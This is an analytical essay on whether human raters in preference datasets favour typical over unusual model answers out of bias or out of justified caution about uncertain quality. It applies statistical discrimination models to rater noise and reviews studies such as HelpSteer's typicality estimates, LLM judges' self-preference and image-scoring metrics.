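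How large a penalty the risk justifies depends on what the evaluator stands to lose. In the table of published papers, a highly novel paper is 1.4 percentage points more likely to land in the top tenth and 1.1 points more likely to land in the bottom tenth. Avoiding such papers makes sense only if, compared with an ordinary paper, a bottom-tenth paper does at least 1.25 times as much harm as a top-tenth paper does good. A funding agency would find that hard to argue, since a failed project costs one grant and a great success can change a field. But the calculation leaves out unpublished failures, which weakens it, and Boudreau and colleagues' reviewers were scoring projects at a stage when such failures could still happen.

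How novel work compares with conventional work also depends on when it is evaluated. Wang and colleagues found that highly novel papers were less likely than conventional ones to be among the most-cited 1 percent over periods shorter than three years, but more likely from the fourth year on. Moderately novel papers took at least nine years to gain a clear advantage. Highly novel papers also had 95 percent higher odds of being in the top 1 percent for citations from outside their own field, but no measurable advantage for citations from within it.

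A journal's Impact Factor, a widely used measure of its standing, counts only citations to papers from the previous two years. So an editor who wants to raise it has a reason to reject papers that may take a decade to attract many citations, even if publishing them would benefit science. Wang and colleagues found that highly novel papers appeared in journals with Impact Factors about 17 percent lower than those of journals that published comparable papers. They couldn't tell whether editors at the leading journals had rejected the novel papers or the researchers had never submitted them there.

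Raters judge an answer even sooner. This matters little for a question about this week's tax deadline, because the answer has to work at once. But someone who asks for research ideas may need months to find out which one was good, and the most novel papers in these studies did worst when experts first judged them.

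## When a rater has reason to avoid uncertain quality

Someone who buys shares takes a risk because nobody yet knows what they will be worth. A rater comparing two answers seems to be in a different position, since she can read both before choosing. She can judge the unusual answer on its own merits, so how often other unusual answers fail seems irrelevant.

This is the main objection to defending her choice as caution, but it depends on the rater being able to tell how good an answer is by reading it. Often she can tell only partly. She may not have checked the facts, and some errors are hard to spot by reading, such as a line of code that fails only when a file is empty. She also doesn't know how other people would take the answer. She can read "So sorry for your Sundays" and still not know whether it will comfort the colleague.

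A rater's own impression is unreliable too. Ghafouri and colleagues examined PRISM, a dataset in which people scored model answers from 1 to 100, and compared the scores that the same person gave to nearly identical exchanges. In about 20 percent of these pairs, the two scores differed by at least 15 points. One person rated the same exchange, a "Hello" and a polite offer of help, three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100.

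If these errors followed a bell curve, a rate of 20 percent would mean that each score had a standard error of about 8 points. But the pairs that differed by 15 points or more differed by 34 on average, while a bell curve would give about 20. So most impressions are probably steadier than they would be with a standard error of 8 points, and a few are far off. Repeated scores also can't be used to find mistakes that a rater makes every time, and someone who misses a false date once will probably miss it again.

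### Combining an impression with an expectation

Economists studying hiring have worked out how someone should use an unreliable impression. *The Statistical Theory of Racism and Sexism* (Phelps, 1972) models an employer who can see an applicant's test score but not her real ability. *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets* (Aigner and Cain, 1977) adds risk aversion. Their formulas also apply to a rater with an impression of an answer's quality.

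Suppose answers of one kind have an average quality μ and a variance σ². The rater's impression s equals the answer's true quality plus an error with variance ν², and both quality and error follow bell curves. Her best estimate is then

estimated quality = μ + [σ² / (σ² + ν²)] × (s − μ)

She starts from the average for that kind of answer and moves part of the way toward her impression. The uncertainty that remains is

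remaining variance = σ²ν² / (σ² + ν²)

A rater who dislikes risk subtracts a/2 times this variance from her estimate, where a measures her risk aversion. In Aigner and Cain's version, losing one point of quality hurts eᵃ times as much as gaining one point helps. Gains and losses therefore count equally when a is zero, and a loss counts about twice as much as an equal gain when a is 0.67.

In the following example, which uses invented numbers, typical answers are better on average and unusual ones vary more in quality. A typical answer and an unusual one both look like a 7 to the rater.

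| | Typical answer | Unusual answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average for its kind (μ) | 6 | 5 |
| Standard deviation for its kind (σ) | 1 | 2 |
| Impression (s) | 7 | 7 |
| Estimate if the noise (ν) is 1 | 6.5 | 6.6 |
| Remaining variance if the noise is 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Estimate if the noise is 2 | 6.2 | 6.0 |
| Remaining variance if the noise is 2 | 0.8 | 2.0 |

When the noise is 1, the rater gives her impression of the typical answer a weight of 1/(1 + 1), or one half. The answer looked one point better than the average for its kind, so she credits it with half a point. Her impression of the unusual answer gets a weight of 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8. That answer looked two points better than the average for its kind, so she credits it with 1.6 points. Her overall estimate is slightly higher for the unusual answer, even though its kind is worse on average. She should still choose the typical answer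 if a exceeds about 0.67.

When the noise is 2, she trusts both impressions less, so her estimates move closer to the averages. The typical answer now comes out 0.2 points ahead, and she would prefer it even if she were not risk-averse.

When an unusual answer looks excellent, the wide spread in quality among such answers works in its favor. If nearly all typical answers deserve between 4 and 8, one that looks like a 9 probably just happened to look better than it is. Unusual answers do sometimes deserve a 9, so the same impression is more believable. Phelps similarly argues that a high test score counts for more if the applicant comes from a group whose abilities vary more widely.

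A bad impression should also lower the rater's estimate more when the spread is wide. Suppose both kinds of answer average 6, the noise is 1 and both answers look like a 5. The rater should estimate the typical answer at 5.5 and the unusual one at 5.2. She therefore has a reason to favour the typical answer when both look poor and the unusual one when both look good.

A rater's judgments may also be noisier for unusual answers than for typical ones, because she has seen fewer of them. Aigner and Cain cite evidence of a similar difference in testing, where the Scholastic Aptitude Test predicted college grades less reliably for black students than for white students. Suppose both kinds of answer have an average quality of 6 with a standard deviation of 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 for typical answers and 2 for unusual ones. If two answers both look like a 7, the estimate is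 6.5 for the typical one and 6.2 for the unusual one. If both look like a 5, the estimates are 5.5 and 5.8, so the unusual answer is rated higher.

Pairs where both answers look bad can test whether raters favour typical text because unusual text is harder to judge. If that is the reason, raters should prefer the more unusual answer in these pairs. Aigner and Cain knew of no wage data with a similar reversal, and they counted this against their own model.

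### Three separate reasons

The rating studies measure how often typical answers win across many pairs. The next table gives the model's predictions of this frequency, with the same standard deviations of 1 and 2 and one answer of each kind drawn at random. "Cautious" means that a is 0.67.

| Noise (ν) | Averages 6 and 5, not cautious | Averages 6 and 5, cautious | Equal averages, not cautious | Equal averages, cautious |
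| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 67% | 67% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 70% | 72% | 50% | 52% |
| 2 | 75% | 83% | 50% | 61% |
| 4 | 86% | 97% | 50% | 79% |

If typical and unusual answers are equally good on average and the rater isn't cautious, she prefers each kind half the time, no matter how widely the unusual answers vary in quality or how badly she judges them. Studies of fiction and of new combinations often found that unusual work varies more in quality, but this variation can't by itself explain a general preference for typical text.

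The lower average quality of unusual answers is enough to make raters prefer typical ones, even without risk aversion. A rater who sees quality perfectly still picks the typical answer 67 percent of the time, because it is more often the better one. Risk aversion doesn't change her choices, since she has no uncertainty to avoid, but it strongly affects a rater who can barely judge the answers.

Weak checking strengthens the preference for typical answers with or without risk aversion, so this pattern does not prove that raters are risk-averse. In the first column, where there is no risk aversion, the preference grows from 67 to 86 percent. A better experiment would keep the difficulty of checking the same and vary how much harm an error could do. Only a cautious rater would lean further toward the typical answer as the possible harm increased.

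### Whose loss counts

How cautious a rater should be depends on who suffers if the answer is bad. A bad answer usually doesn't hurt the rater, who gets the same pay either way. But she may worry about looking careless, especially if her employer compares her choices with other raters'. Her safest choice is then the answer she expects the others to choose, which will often be the familiar one. Choosing it protects her job, but the engineers learn little about which answer would serve a user better.

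A rater's best reason for caution is the user, who gets one answer to his question and has to live with the result. But users have much more at stake in a question about medicine than in a request for a limerick, so no single level of caution can suit them all.

The argument for caution is weaker for the developer, which serves millions of people. Aigner and Cain doubted that risk aversion could explain the pay gap between black and white workers, which they put at perhaps 10 to 30 percent for the same schooling. One of their reasons was that large firms can insure themselves by hiring thousands of people. Some will be better than expected and some worse, and these differences roughly cancel out. The same applies to answers. If each has a remaining variance of 2, the average quality of 10,000 independent answers has a standard deviation of only 0.014. A developer that cared only about average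 quality would therefore have almost no reason to avoid uncertain answers.

That calculation works only if the errors are independent, but training spreads a preference through all of a model's answers, so a mistake in the preference affects all of them. Some losses also don't average out, such as a lawsuit over one dangerous answer. And better answers for a thousand other users don't help the person who got the dangerous one.

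Aigner and Cain also argued that competition would limit the wage penalty for workers who are hard to judge. The least cautious employers would hire them cheaply, which would raise their wages. Preference pairs lack this correction, because a rater earns nothing by spotting an undervalued answer and her choice is just one of many.

Their remaining argument applies much better to raters. If uncertainty about workers is expensive, firms have a reason to develop better tests. Developers can likewise give raters more time, a search engine or a specialist's help. In the first example, reducing the noise from 2 to 1 cuts the remaining variance of the unusual answer from 2.0 to 0.8 and puts its estimate above the typical answer's. If the developer could have made checking easier at little cost, the rater's caution may be reasonable for her and still leave the data worse than they had to be.

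### Right on average and unfair to the exception

Phelps compares the employer to a traveller in a strange town choosing between dinner at his hotel and dinner elsewhere. If he always eats out without investigating, he will sometimes miss a better meal at the hotel. The rule is still rational if finding out about restaurants takes enough time or money and he believes the hotel is worse at least half the time. Economists call it statistical discrimination when an employer similarly uses race or sex as a substitute for information about the applicant.

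Phelps notes that the economist Kenneth Arrow discovered the theory independently. According to Fang and Moro's *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action* (2010), Arrow's version applies only when an employer can see a worker's group at no cost, must pay to find out how productive the worker is, and already has some idea of how productivity varies within each group. A rater is in a similar position. She notices at once that an answer is odd, would need time to check it, and already has expectations about the quality of odd answers.

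Borjas and Goldberg's *Biased Screening and Discrimination in the Labor Market* summarises Arrow's theory, in which equally productive workers may then receive different wages. Equally good answers can also have different chances of winning. In the earlier example with a noise of 2, if both answers deserve a 7, the typical one wins 57 percent of the time, or 71 percent with a cautious rater. With a cautious rater, even an unusual answer that deserves an 8 loses slightly more often than it wins. Her estimates are correct on average across all the unusual answers she sees, but she undervalues the best of them.

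Economists have disagreed about whether to call this discrimination. Aigner and Cain point out that in Phelps's model, employers pay each worker according to her expected productivity, so two groups with the same average ability get the same average pay. They apply the term only when groups with equal average ability get unequal average pay, which happens in their own model once employers dislike risk. The table of win rates has the same pattern, since two kinds of answers with equal average quality win equally often until the rater becomes cautious. Phelps was less concerned with the definition and wrote that discrimination is "no less damaging to its victims for being statistical".

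A preference for typical answers harms users who would have been better served by an unusual one, and possibly people whose ordinary way of writing seems unusual to the model or the rater. For example, a base model trained on little Jamaican English may assign a low probability to an ordinary Jamaican sentence. Marking that sentence down for being unusual comes close to statistical discrimination in the original sense.

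This reasoning assumes that the rater's expectations are accurate. Aigner and Cain defend the assumption for employers by arguing that firms that misjudge a group lose money to firms that don't. Raters don't get this correction, because nobody tells them that an answer they rejected was excellent. If a rater thinks unusual answers average 4 when they average 5, her estimate for the unusual answer in the noisier example falls from 6.0 to 5.5. She may also have based her expectations on the wrong texts, since unusual phrases carried a risk in the models' fiction that didn't show up in the *New Yorker*.

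Her expectations could also be accurate partly because raters hold them. Fang and Moro explain that Phelps's theory starts from an existing difference between groups, while in Arrow's theory employers' beliefs can create the difference. If employers expect few workers from one group to have a skill, those workers have less reason to learn it, and the expectation comes true.

Noisier judgments may be enough to start this process. In a 1983 model by Lundberg and Startz, which Fang and Moro also describe, workers invest in their skills in proportion to the weight employers give their test scores. If that weight drops from 0.5 to 0.2, investment falls by 60 percent. Similarly, if raters can hardly tell good unusual answers from bad ones, training on their choices might do little to improve a language model's unusual answers.

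### Weighing what could have gone wrong

Raters might also avoid an unusual answer because of what the model will do after learning from it. Suppose a rater watches a self-driving car take a short route along the edge of a cliff and arrive safely, and then watches it take a longer route inland. She should choose the cliff route if the car will copy it perfectly, but the inland route if the car is likely to swerve now and then.

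Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, use this example to argue that raters should consider what the trained system will be capable of. This answers the opening objection differently, because it applies even if the rater knows exactly how good each answer is. For example, an unusual eulogy may be superb, but a model that learns to imitate it may mostly produce embarrassing ones.

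In the simplest case, a safe move earns 0 points and a risky move leads to a further choice that wins or loses 10 points. A rater should reward the risky move only if the trained system would then choose correctly more than half the time.

Dandekar and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated agent on a grid of 49 squares, where reaching the goal earned 200 points and going over a cliff lost 200. The agent made some of its moves at random. A simulated rater chose between routes based on an assumed rate of random moves, which could be wrong. Training generally worked best when the assumed rate was close to the true one. When half of the agent's moves were random, training with a rater that assumed none were led to an average score of −8.5, compared with −7.4 for a rater that assumed the right rate.

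Too much caution caused a larger loss. When the agent made no random moves, a rater who assumed that half its moves would be random lowered the average score from 7.9 to 3.5. The sizes of these losses depend on the layout of the grid, so they are weak evidence about text. But they are a reason not to assume that caution is harmless, particularly since models have become much more capable and a rater may still be guarding against the failures of older ones.

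The researchers also checked whether people think this way. They asked 259 participants to compare 15 pairs of simulated driving videos. The driving in every video was legal, but one car in each pair drove faster and left less room for error. Before starting, one group watched the car drive well, a second group watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third group saw neither video. The researchers then removed people who failed attention checks and evened out the groups, which left 46 people in each.

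People who had seen the crash chose the careful driving more often than people who had seen the car drive well (p = 0.015). The effect was small. If one picked a person at random from each of these groups, the person who had seen the crash would be more cautious about 65 percent of the time, ignoring ties. The group that saw no introductory video didn't differ measurably from either of the others.

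So people can consider what might have gone wrong, at least after a vivid reminder. The result is weaker evidence about what raters do without a reminder, and the instructions probably encouraged such thinking by telling all participants that their choices would improve a self-driving car. The analysis also used only the choices participants felt extremely confident about. A badly worded answer may not bring to mind any harm as easy to picture as a car crash. It is still unclear whether people comparing texts weigh possible failures in the same way, and whether they favour typical answers more when checking is hard.

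### A drug dose, a eulogy and a joke

Suppose a user asks how much of a painkiller an adult can safely take in a day. Caution is right here because a dangerous answer does far more harm than an excellent one does good. In the example with a noise of 2, an answer that looks like a 7 has a 0.7 percent chance of really being below 4 if it is typical, and an 8 percent chance if it is unusual. If a score below 4 means the advice is dangerous, a rater who can't check the answers should choose the typical one.

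The formula for risk aversion is too simple for this case because variance includes good surprises as well as bad ones. Suppose one answer has a 90 percent chance of deserving a 6 and a 10 percent chance of deserving a 1. Another has a 90 percent chance of deserving a 5 and a 10 percent chance of deserving a 10. Both have an average of 5.5 and a variance of 2.25, so the formula discounts them equally, but anyone worried about an overdose would choose the second.

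Typical wording is also a poor guide to whether a dose is correct. If the model writes 40 grams where it should have written 4, the answer may still read like a leaflet. The rater should worry much more about an unfamiliar number than about unfamiliar wording. She can also look the dose up in a minute, which removes most of the uncertainty that justified her caution.

A eulogy is harder for the rater to check, because she never met the dead man and doesn't know what his family would find touching or offensive. But the user does know, and he will normally read the eulogy before he delivers it, so he can cut a line that seems wrong or use a standard eulogy instead. If he were going to read it aloud without seeing it first, she would be wise to pick the conventional one.

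Being able to reject a bad draft can reverse the right choice. In the example with a noise of 2, the typical draft has the higher estimate, 6.2 against 6.0. Suppose the user can tell how good a draft is and has a standard eulogy worth 6 to use if the draft is worse. The typical draft then leaves him with an average of 6.47, and the unusual one with 6.56. The possible failures matter less because he won't use them, but he still benefits from the possible successes. The user's risk is therefore smaller than the rater's uncertainty suggests, unless he is too upset or hurried to judge the draft himself.

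A rater's judgment of a joke contains little noise, and a failed joke usually wastes only a few seconds of the user's time. So she should often choose the unusual joke if it seems as funny as the familiar one. If neither makes her laugh, she has some reason to choose the familiar one. For example, with a noise of 1, she would estimate the quality of a joke that looks like a 4 at 5.0 if it is typical and 4.2 if it is unusual.

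A rater may laugh at a joke that the user's audience won't find funny. A joke in a wedding speech can humiliate somebody in front of a hundred guests, so the rater has good reason to prefer one that has worked at other weddings.

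## Whether the measured preference is bias or unmeasured quality

People who call the raters' preference a bias may mean measurement bias, where ratings differ systematically from the quality engineers want to measure. They may mean rater error, where a rater's choices work against her own aims. They may also mean collective harm, where each choice is sensible but thousands of them together produce a bad result, such as a model that offers every bereaved colleague the same condolence.

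A measured preference can be biased even when raters make no errors. In the estimation model, a rater who can barely check two equally good answers is right to lean toward the typical one. But an engineer who treats the rater's choices as a measure of quality will wrongly conclude that the typical answers are better.

Measurement bias also depends on what the engineer wanted to measure. If he wanted to know which answer a user should accept without checking, the cautious rater's choices may be what he needs. To show rater error, he would have to know what she was trying to do, and rating datasets seldom record that. Collective harm depends on how training uses the choices, and could occur even if every rating were accurate.

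### How strongly typicality predicts ratings

Zhang and colleagues (ICML 2026) call raters' preference for typical text a typicality bias. Their main evidence comes from a dataset of 37,120 rated answers described in *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023). A model with 43 billion parameters wrote four answers to each prompt, and about 200 American contractors scored them from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

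The contractors scored each answer on its own and never chose between two. Zhang and colleagues made the preference pairs afterwards, by putting together two answers to the same prompt and counting the one with the higher helpfulness score as the winner. They found 6,874 pairs in which both answers had the same correctness score. They then measured each answer's typicality with two large base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM-4.5, and fitted the equation

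log-odds that A beats B = α × (typicality of A − typicality of B)

The typicality weight α was 0.57 with Llama and 0.65 with GLM, each with a standard error of 0.07. An answer that is more typical by 1 nat per token therefore has odds of winning of about 1.8 to 1 with Llama and 1.9 to 1 with GLM. The two condolence notes differ by 1.82 nats per word, so an α of 0.57 predicts that "loss" beats "Sundays" 74 percent of the time, if the equation holds for such a large gap.

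Most pairs in the data are much closer. The reported odds imply that the gap in typicality has a standard deviation of about 0.6 nats, and an answer that is more typical by this amount wins 59 or 60 percent of the time. Zhang and colleagues describe the effect as a rise of 17 to 19 percentage points. This is the difference in win rate between an answer one standard deviation less typical than its rival, which wins about 41 percent of the time, and an answer one standard deviation more typical.

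They also fitted the equation to 28,283 pairs, including pairs with different correctness scores, and added the difference in correctness as a second predictor. This gave an α of 0.46 or 0.49. The typicality gaps were about twice as wide in this larger set, so answers that differ in correctness tend to differ more in typicality. This hints that typicality isn't independent of quality, though it doesn't show which one influences the other.

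These estimates use the average log-probability per token, while the theory that Zhang and colleagues build on them uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For an answer of 100 tokens, an average gap of 1 nat is a total gap of 100 nats. We therefore can't put an α of 0.57 directly into their formula for how training changes a model.

Four further datasets show a similar tendency. Zhang and colleagues took 2,500 pairs from each and counted how often the preferred answer was also the more typical one, using five smaller base models. This happened 54 to 62 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. They did not adjust for correctness here, so typical answers may have been preferred only because they were more often right. GPT-4 also supplied the ratings in one of the datasets, UltraFeedback, so those results are not direct evidence about people.

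Larger base models' typicality scores generally agreed with the ratings more often. This may be because the scores better reflect what readers find familiar. Larger models may also be better at giving low scores to text that doesn't make sense, in which case their scores measure quality more closely.

Zhang and colleagues explain the preference with findings from psychology that people tend to like what is easy to read and what they have met before, and to examine a text less critically if it fits what they already believe. But HelpSteer contains no reading times or other evidence that any of this affected the contractors. And a rater who rewards ease of reading isn't necessarily making an error, since easy reading can help the user.

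### What a correctness score leaves out

The equation behind the estimate is

rating = true quality + α × typicality + noise

Zhang and colleagues use correctness as the measure of true quality. Their noise term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in a comparison of two answers to the same prompt. The equation therefore omits other differences between equally correct answers, such as clarity or tone. If clearer answers also tend to be more typical, the estimate of α will include some of the raters' preference for clarity.

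There is reason to expect a link between typical wording and clarity. "Switch off the power, then remove the cover" and "Prior to removal of the cover, let the power have been caused to cease" give the same correct instruction, but the second is less typical and harder to follow.

The table below shows how this could produce the whole effect. It contains 100 invented pairs, each with a typical and an unusual answer that are equally correct. The raters don't care about typicality. They choose the clearer answer 80 percent of the time and choose at random if the two are equally clear.

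| | Pairs | Typical answer wins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Typical answer is clearer | 45 | 36 |
| Both are equally clear | 40 | 20 |
| Unusual answer is clearer | 15 | 3 |
| Total | 100 | 59 |

The typical answer wins 59 percent of the time, about as often as in the real data when it is one standard deviation more typical. If the typical answer were clearer in only 35 pairs and less clear in 20, it would win about 54.5 percent of the time, and clarity would explain half of its advantage.

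In terms of the equation, the approximate relation is

measured α = direct α + (effect of clarity on the log-odds × rise in clarity per nat of typicality)

Suppose one more point of clarity raises the log-odds of winning by 1, and clarity rises by 0.3 points for each nat of typicality. Clarity then accounts for 0.3 of the measured 0.57, leaving 0.27 for typicality itself. The measured 0.57 could also be too low. Saakyan and colleagues found that unusual phrases were more often creative, and if HelpSteer's unusual answers were more vivid, raters' preference for typicality itself would be stronger than 0.57.

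Controlled comparisons show that raters can appear to favor a feature in ordinary rating data even if people don't like the feature itself. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 pairs from a dataset used to train reward models. When only one answer contained jargon, the people and models behind the ratings chose it 54.4 percent of the time, which is within the range that Zhang and colleagues found for typical answers. Bharadwaj and colleagues then made new pairs that differed mainly in one feature: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. On average across the five features, people slightly preferred the answer with less of the feature (a correlation of −0.12).

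### Evidence from the other scores

HelpSteer's raters also scored coherence, which Wang and colleagues define as consistency and clarity of expression. Coherence had a correlation of 0.63 with helpfulness, so raters tended to rate answers as more helpful when they found them clearer.

Wang and colleagues, who made the dataset, tested a model trained on it and measured the coherence of its answers by how predictable they were to a base model, treating more predictable answers as better. They were therefore using typicality to measure quality, while Zhang and colleagues used it to measure a bias. Wang and colleagues chose Llama 2 13B as the base model because it could almost always tell a text from a shuffled copy. That is an easy test, and passing it doesn't show that small differences in typicality reflect differences in clarity.

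The best reply to the objection comes from the same dataset. Correctness had a correlation of 0.8525 with helpfulness, so it alone accounts for 72.7 percent of the variation in helpfulness scores. Adding coherence, complexity and verbosity raises this only to 73.0 percent. If clarity explained much of the preference for typical answers, we would expect the coherence scores to add more.

The reply isn't decisive, because those percentages describe all the answers, while the estimate of α comes from only some pairs. A pair needs two different helpfulness scores to have a winner, so Zhang and colleagues presumably left out pairs with equal scores. In each of the remaining 6,874 pairs, raters had found one answer more helpful despite giving both the same correctness score. Clarity may matter more in these pairs than in the dataset as a whole. Coherence scores were also high, averaging 3.3 out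 of 4, and such a coarse scale would miss small differences in clarity.

A coarse correctness score causes a similar problem. If a rater gives a 3 to any answer whose correctness is really between 2.5 and 3.5, two answers that both got a 3 may still differ by almost a point. A base model's probabilities may reflect some of the difference that the score missed. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) shows that adjusting for an imprecise measure can make an irrelevant variable look important. The risk is highest when the sample is large and the measure is moderately reliable, and in some cases a false finding is almost certain. The p-value in the analysis, below 10⁻¹⁴, makes chance an implausible explanation but doesn't show whether α contains some unmeasured correctness.

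That unmeasured part may be small. When Zenn and Geiping compared answers to the same question, the more probable ones were not correct more often on average, except in mathematics. Length is a more obvious omission from the equation. In HelpSteer, helpfulness correlated with verbosity at 0.26, and longer answers usually have lower average surprise.

Researchers could test some of these possibilities with existing data by adding coherence and length to the equation and seeing how far α falls. They could also repeat the analysis on the successor dataset that *HelpSteer2* (2024) describes, which scores correctness and helpfulness separately. Zhang and colleagues report only the simpler count for that dataset. Its correctness and helpfulness scores have a correlation of 0.94, so correctness accounts for 89 percent of the variation in helpfulness, leaving less for clarity or anything else to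 explain. Verbosity has a correlation of only 0.06 with helpfulness.

Even a large fall in α would have two possible explanations. A model that has understood the question may tend to write text that is both clear and typical, so that typicality has no effect of its own. Or typical wording may make an answer clearer, in which case people benefit from typicality itself. According to *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors*, both kinds of explanation can produce the same correlations and call for the same statistical test. For example, in a link between how much people eat and their blood pressure, salt intake could be a confounder or a mediator. Finding out which explanation is right for typicality requires changing the wording and checking whether the text becomes clearer.

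### The same dispute about model judges

Researchers have had a similar argument about language models that judge answers, which often favour their own. This could be bias, or their answers could be better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) tested this using questions with known right answers. Stronger models favoured their own answers more, but much of this preference was correct because their answers were better. On questions they were bad at, judges still tended to favour their own wrong answers, though less so when they reasoned at length before deciding.

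If human raters behave like judges choosing between their own work and somebody else's, most of their preference for typical answers could be a response to quality, and the rest could be bias on questions they can't answer themselves. But human raters aren't judging their own work, so the comparison only shows that such a split is possible.

*Who Judges Matters* (2026) gives some support to the view that typicality matters in addition to quality. It examines judges that favour answers from models in their own family. These judges assigned their own family's answers about twice the probability per token that they assigned to other families' answers. After adjustment for a quality score, style and length, the weight on belonging to the same family was 0.299. It fell to 0.116 when the analysis also included how probable the judge found each answer. Most of the judges' apparent preference for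 their own family was therefore tied to typicality, which still predicted their choices after the adjustments.

But here, as in the analysis of human raters, a judge may favour a probable answer because it is familiar or because the quality score missed something good about it. The researchers do not determine which explanation is correct.

### Training changes writing more than judging

If preference pairs teach a model to like typical text, it might also apply that taste when it judges other models' writing. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested this on two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. Models from each stage of training, from the base model onward, wrote very short stories for ten prompts. The models then judged pairs of stories written by the other family.

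Training made the writing more predictable. Stories by trained OLMo-2 models were 7 to 9 percent less surprising per token than stories by their own base model, as measured by the other family's base model. For trained Zephyr models, the drop was 24 to 25 percent. Nearly all of the drop in both families came when the models learned to imitate example answers, before they learned from preference pairs, so human caution about unusual text can't have been the main cause in these models.

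Training hardly changed the models' preference for predictable stories when they acted as judges. The researchers showed each judge 200 pairs, asked which story was better, and measured the probability it gave to each choice. For an average pair, training raised the probability of choosing the more predictable story by less than 1 percentage point in every trained judge. The estimate is imprecise because there were only ten prompts, but a rise of more than about 3 points is unlikely. By comparison, an α of 0.57 would put the probability of choosing the more predictable story in an average pair about 6 points above an even chance.

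So these judges probably didn't acquire a preference as strong as the one measured in HelpSteer. This is weak evidence about human raters, though, because the ratings used to train Zephyr came from GPT-4, and a model may learn to write in the way raters reward without learning to judge as they do. The two stories in each pair also came from different stages of training, so a judge could favour the more trained model's story for reasons unrelated to predictability. Adjusting for this in the longer stories reversed several of the estimated preferences, so the researchers make no claim about whether the judges like or dislike predictable text.

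The wording of the question mattered more. Every judge usually chose a story over a copy with its words in random order when asked which text was better. When the question was which text was more creative, none of the trained judges reliably chose the original, and one Zephyr model chose the scrambled copy 87 percent of the time. It seems to have treated "creative" as "unusual". A judge with a low preference for typical text may therefore still be a poor judge of quality.

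### A failed attempt to hold quality fixed

A cleaner test would compare equally good stories that differ in predictability and were written by one model at one stage of training. Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to get such pairs from the final Zephyr model in three ways. They asked it for an improbable story, raised the temperature from 1.0 to 1.3, or searched its ordinary stories for pairs that differed in predictability.

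Asking for an improbable story didn't make the stories less predictable. The model tended to write about apocalypses and hidden rooms, topics to which a base model may assign high probability. The other two methods worked, so the two researchers read four pairs from each without knowing which story was which. They scored every story from 1 to 5 on how coherent, complete and true to its prompt it was.

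| Method | Average rise in surprise (nats per token) | Scores of the stories meant to be less predictable | Scores of their partners |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Higher temperature | 0.77 | 2, 3, 4, 4 | 5, 5, 5, 5 |
| Choosing among ordinary stories | 0.18 | 1, 2, 4, 4.5 | 2, 3, 3.5, 4 |

The criterion set in advance required every less predictable story to score at least 3, with a median of at least 4. Both methods failed to meet it. One story contradicts itself in a way that a rater could mark down without preferring conventional text: a map shows a river, the next line calls the river long gone and asks why it is missing from the map, and a later passage supposes that someone erased it.

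One of the high-temperature stories was more predictable than its partner. When the 16 stories are sorted by measured surprise rather than temperature, three of the eight less predictable ones scored 2 or lower, compared with one of the eight more predictable ones. The medians were close, at 4 and 3.75. This would fit unusual text having a greater chance of a very low score, with little difference in typical scores. The readers preferred the more predictable story in six of the eight pairs.

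Eight pairs are far too few to establish any of this. The only raters were the two researchers, who discussed their scores until they agreed, so there is no record of how often they disagreed at first. They had also picked the four pairs of ordinary stories because those differed most in surprise. They didn't show any of the eight pairs to a model judge, so they couldn't answer the original question.

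Their warning still applies. A judge who marks down unpredictable text may be marking down incoherence, and may be right to. Researchers who want to call this a bias have to show separately that the unpredictable texts were good. HelpSteer's answers were probably incoherent less often than the high-temperature stories, since Wang and colleagues excluded the least likely words when generating the answers. But Zhang and colleagues haven't shown that the less typical answer in each pair was as good in every respect other than correctness.

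### Declaring what counts as bias

More votes of the same kind wouldn't show whether the preference is bias or unmeasured quality. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, prove this for a model in which each rater's votes depend on an answer's quality and on a personal leaning toward some feature, such as length or a name that suggests a particular gender.

Suppose typical wording adds nothing to quality, and three raters lean toward it by 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 on the log-odds scale. Every vote would be equally likely if typical wording added 0.5 to quality and the raters' leanings were −0.3, 0 and 0.3. With enough shared comparisons, researchers can estimate from the votes how the raters' leanings differ, but not how much of the average leaning is a response to real quality.

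If raters differed widely in how much they preferred typical text, they could not all be following the same standard of quality. But HelpSteer's α is an average over many raters, and we can't tell from votes alone whether that average reflects bias or quality. Zhang and colleagues can conclude more because they also have a separate measure of quality, the correctness score, but their conclusion is only as good as that measure.

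Ferrara and colleagues offer a training method for removing the influence of a feature that engineers have declared irrelevant. They tested it on votes by 227 people who tended to favour longer answers. Ordinary preference training made the model's answers longer, and their method removed about half of that increase without lowering the judged quality. But engineers have to choose the feature and how often the trained model should show it, which Ferrara and colleagues call "a normative decision".

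If raters prefer a text because its signature reveals the writer's race, that preference is clearly bias, since the name doesn't make the text more useful. A preference for typical text is harder to classify, because typicality includes both standard date formats, which help readers, and stock metaphors, which may bore them. Removing the influence of typicality altogether would penalise clear instructions along with clichés.

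### When the typical choice is wrong

If a request has only one right answer, engineers can test whether a preference for typical answers is bias, and don't have to settle the question by declaration. Roy, Bhatia and Eger (2026) used such requests in *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* to test programs that score pictures. One request, for example, might call for a pondside scene with some animal in front and a single small branch behind it. The picture that matches shows a cockroach and one branch. The other shows a cat, a more typical animal, but gets the branch wrong.

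Six people compared 900 such pairs and chose the picture that better matched the request. The majority picked the correct one in 91 percent of the animal pairs, 86 percent of the pairs showing people and 82 percent of the pairs showing objects. So when people can check a picture and know what to check, they mostly reject a typical picture that has an error.

The scoring programs did much worse. PickScore and HPSv2 were both trained on human preferences. PickScore gave the correct picture the higher score in only 31 to 34 percent of pairs, and HPSv2 did so in 25 to 38 percent. A program whose scores didn't depend on the branches would be right about half the time, so something must have made these two score the typical picture higher. GPT-5 was right in 51 to 56 percent of pairs.

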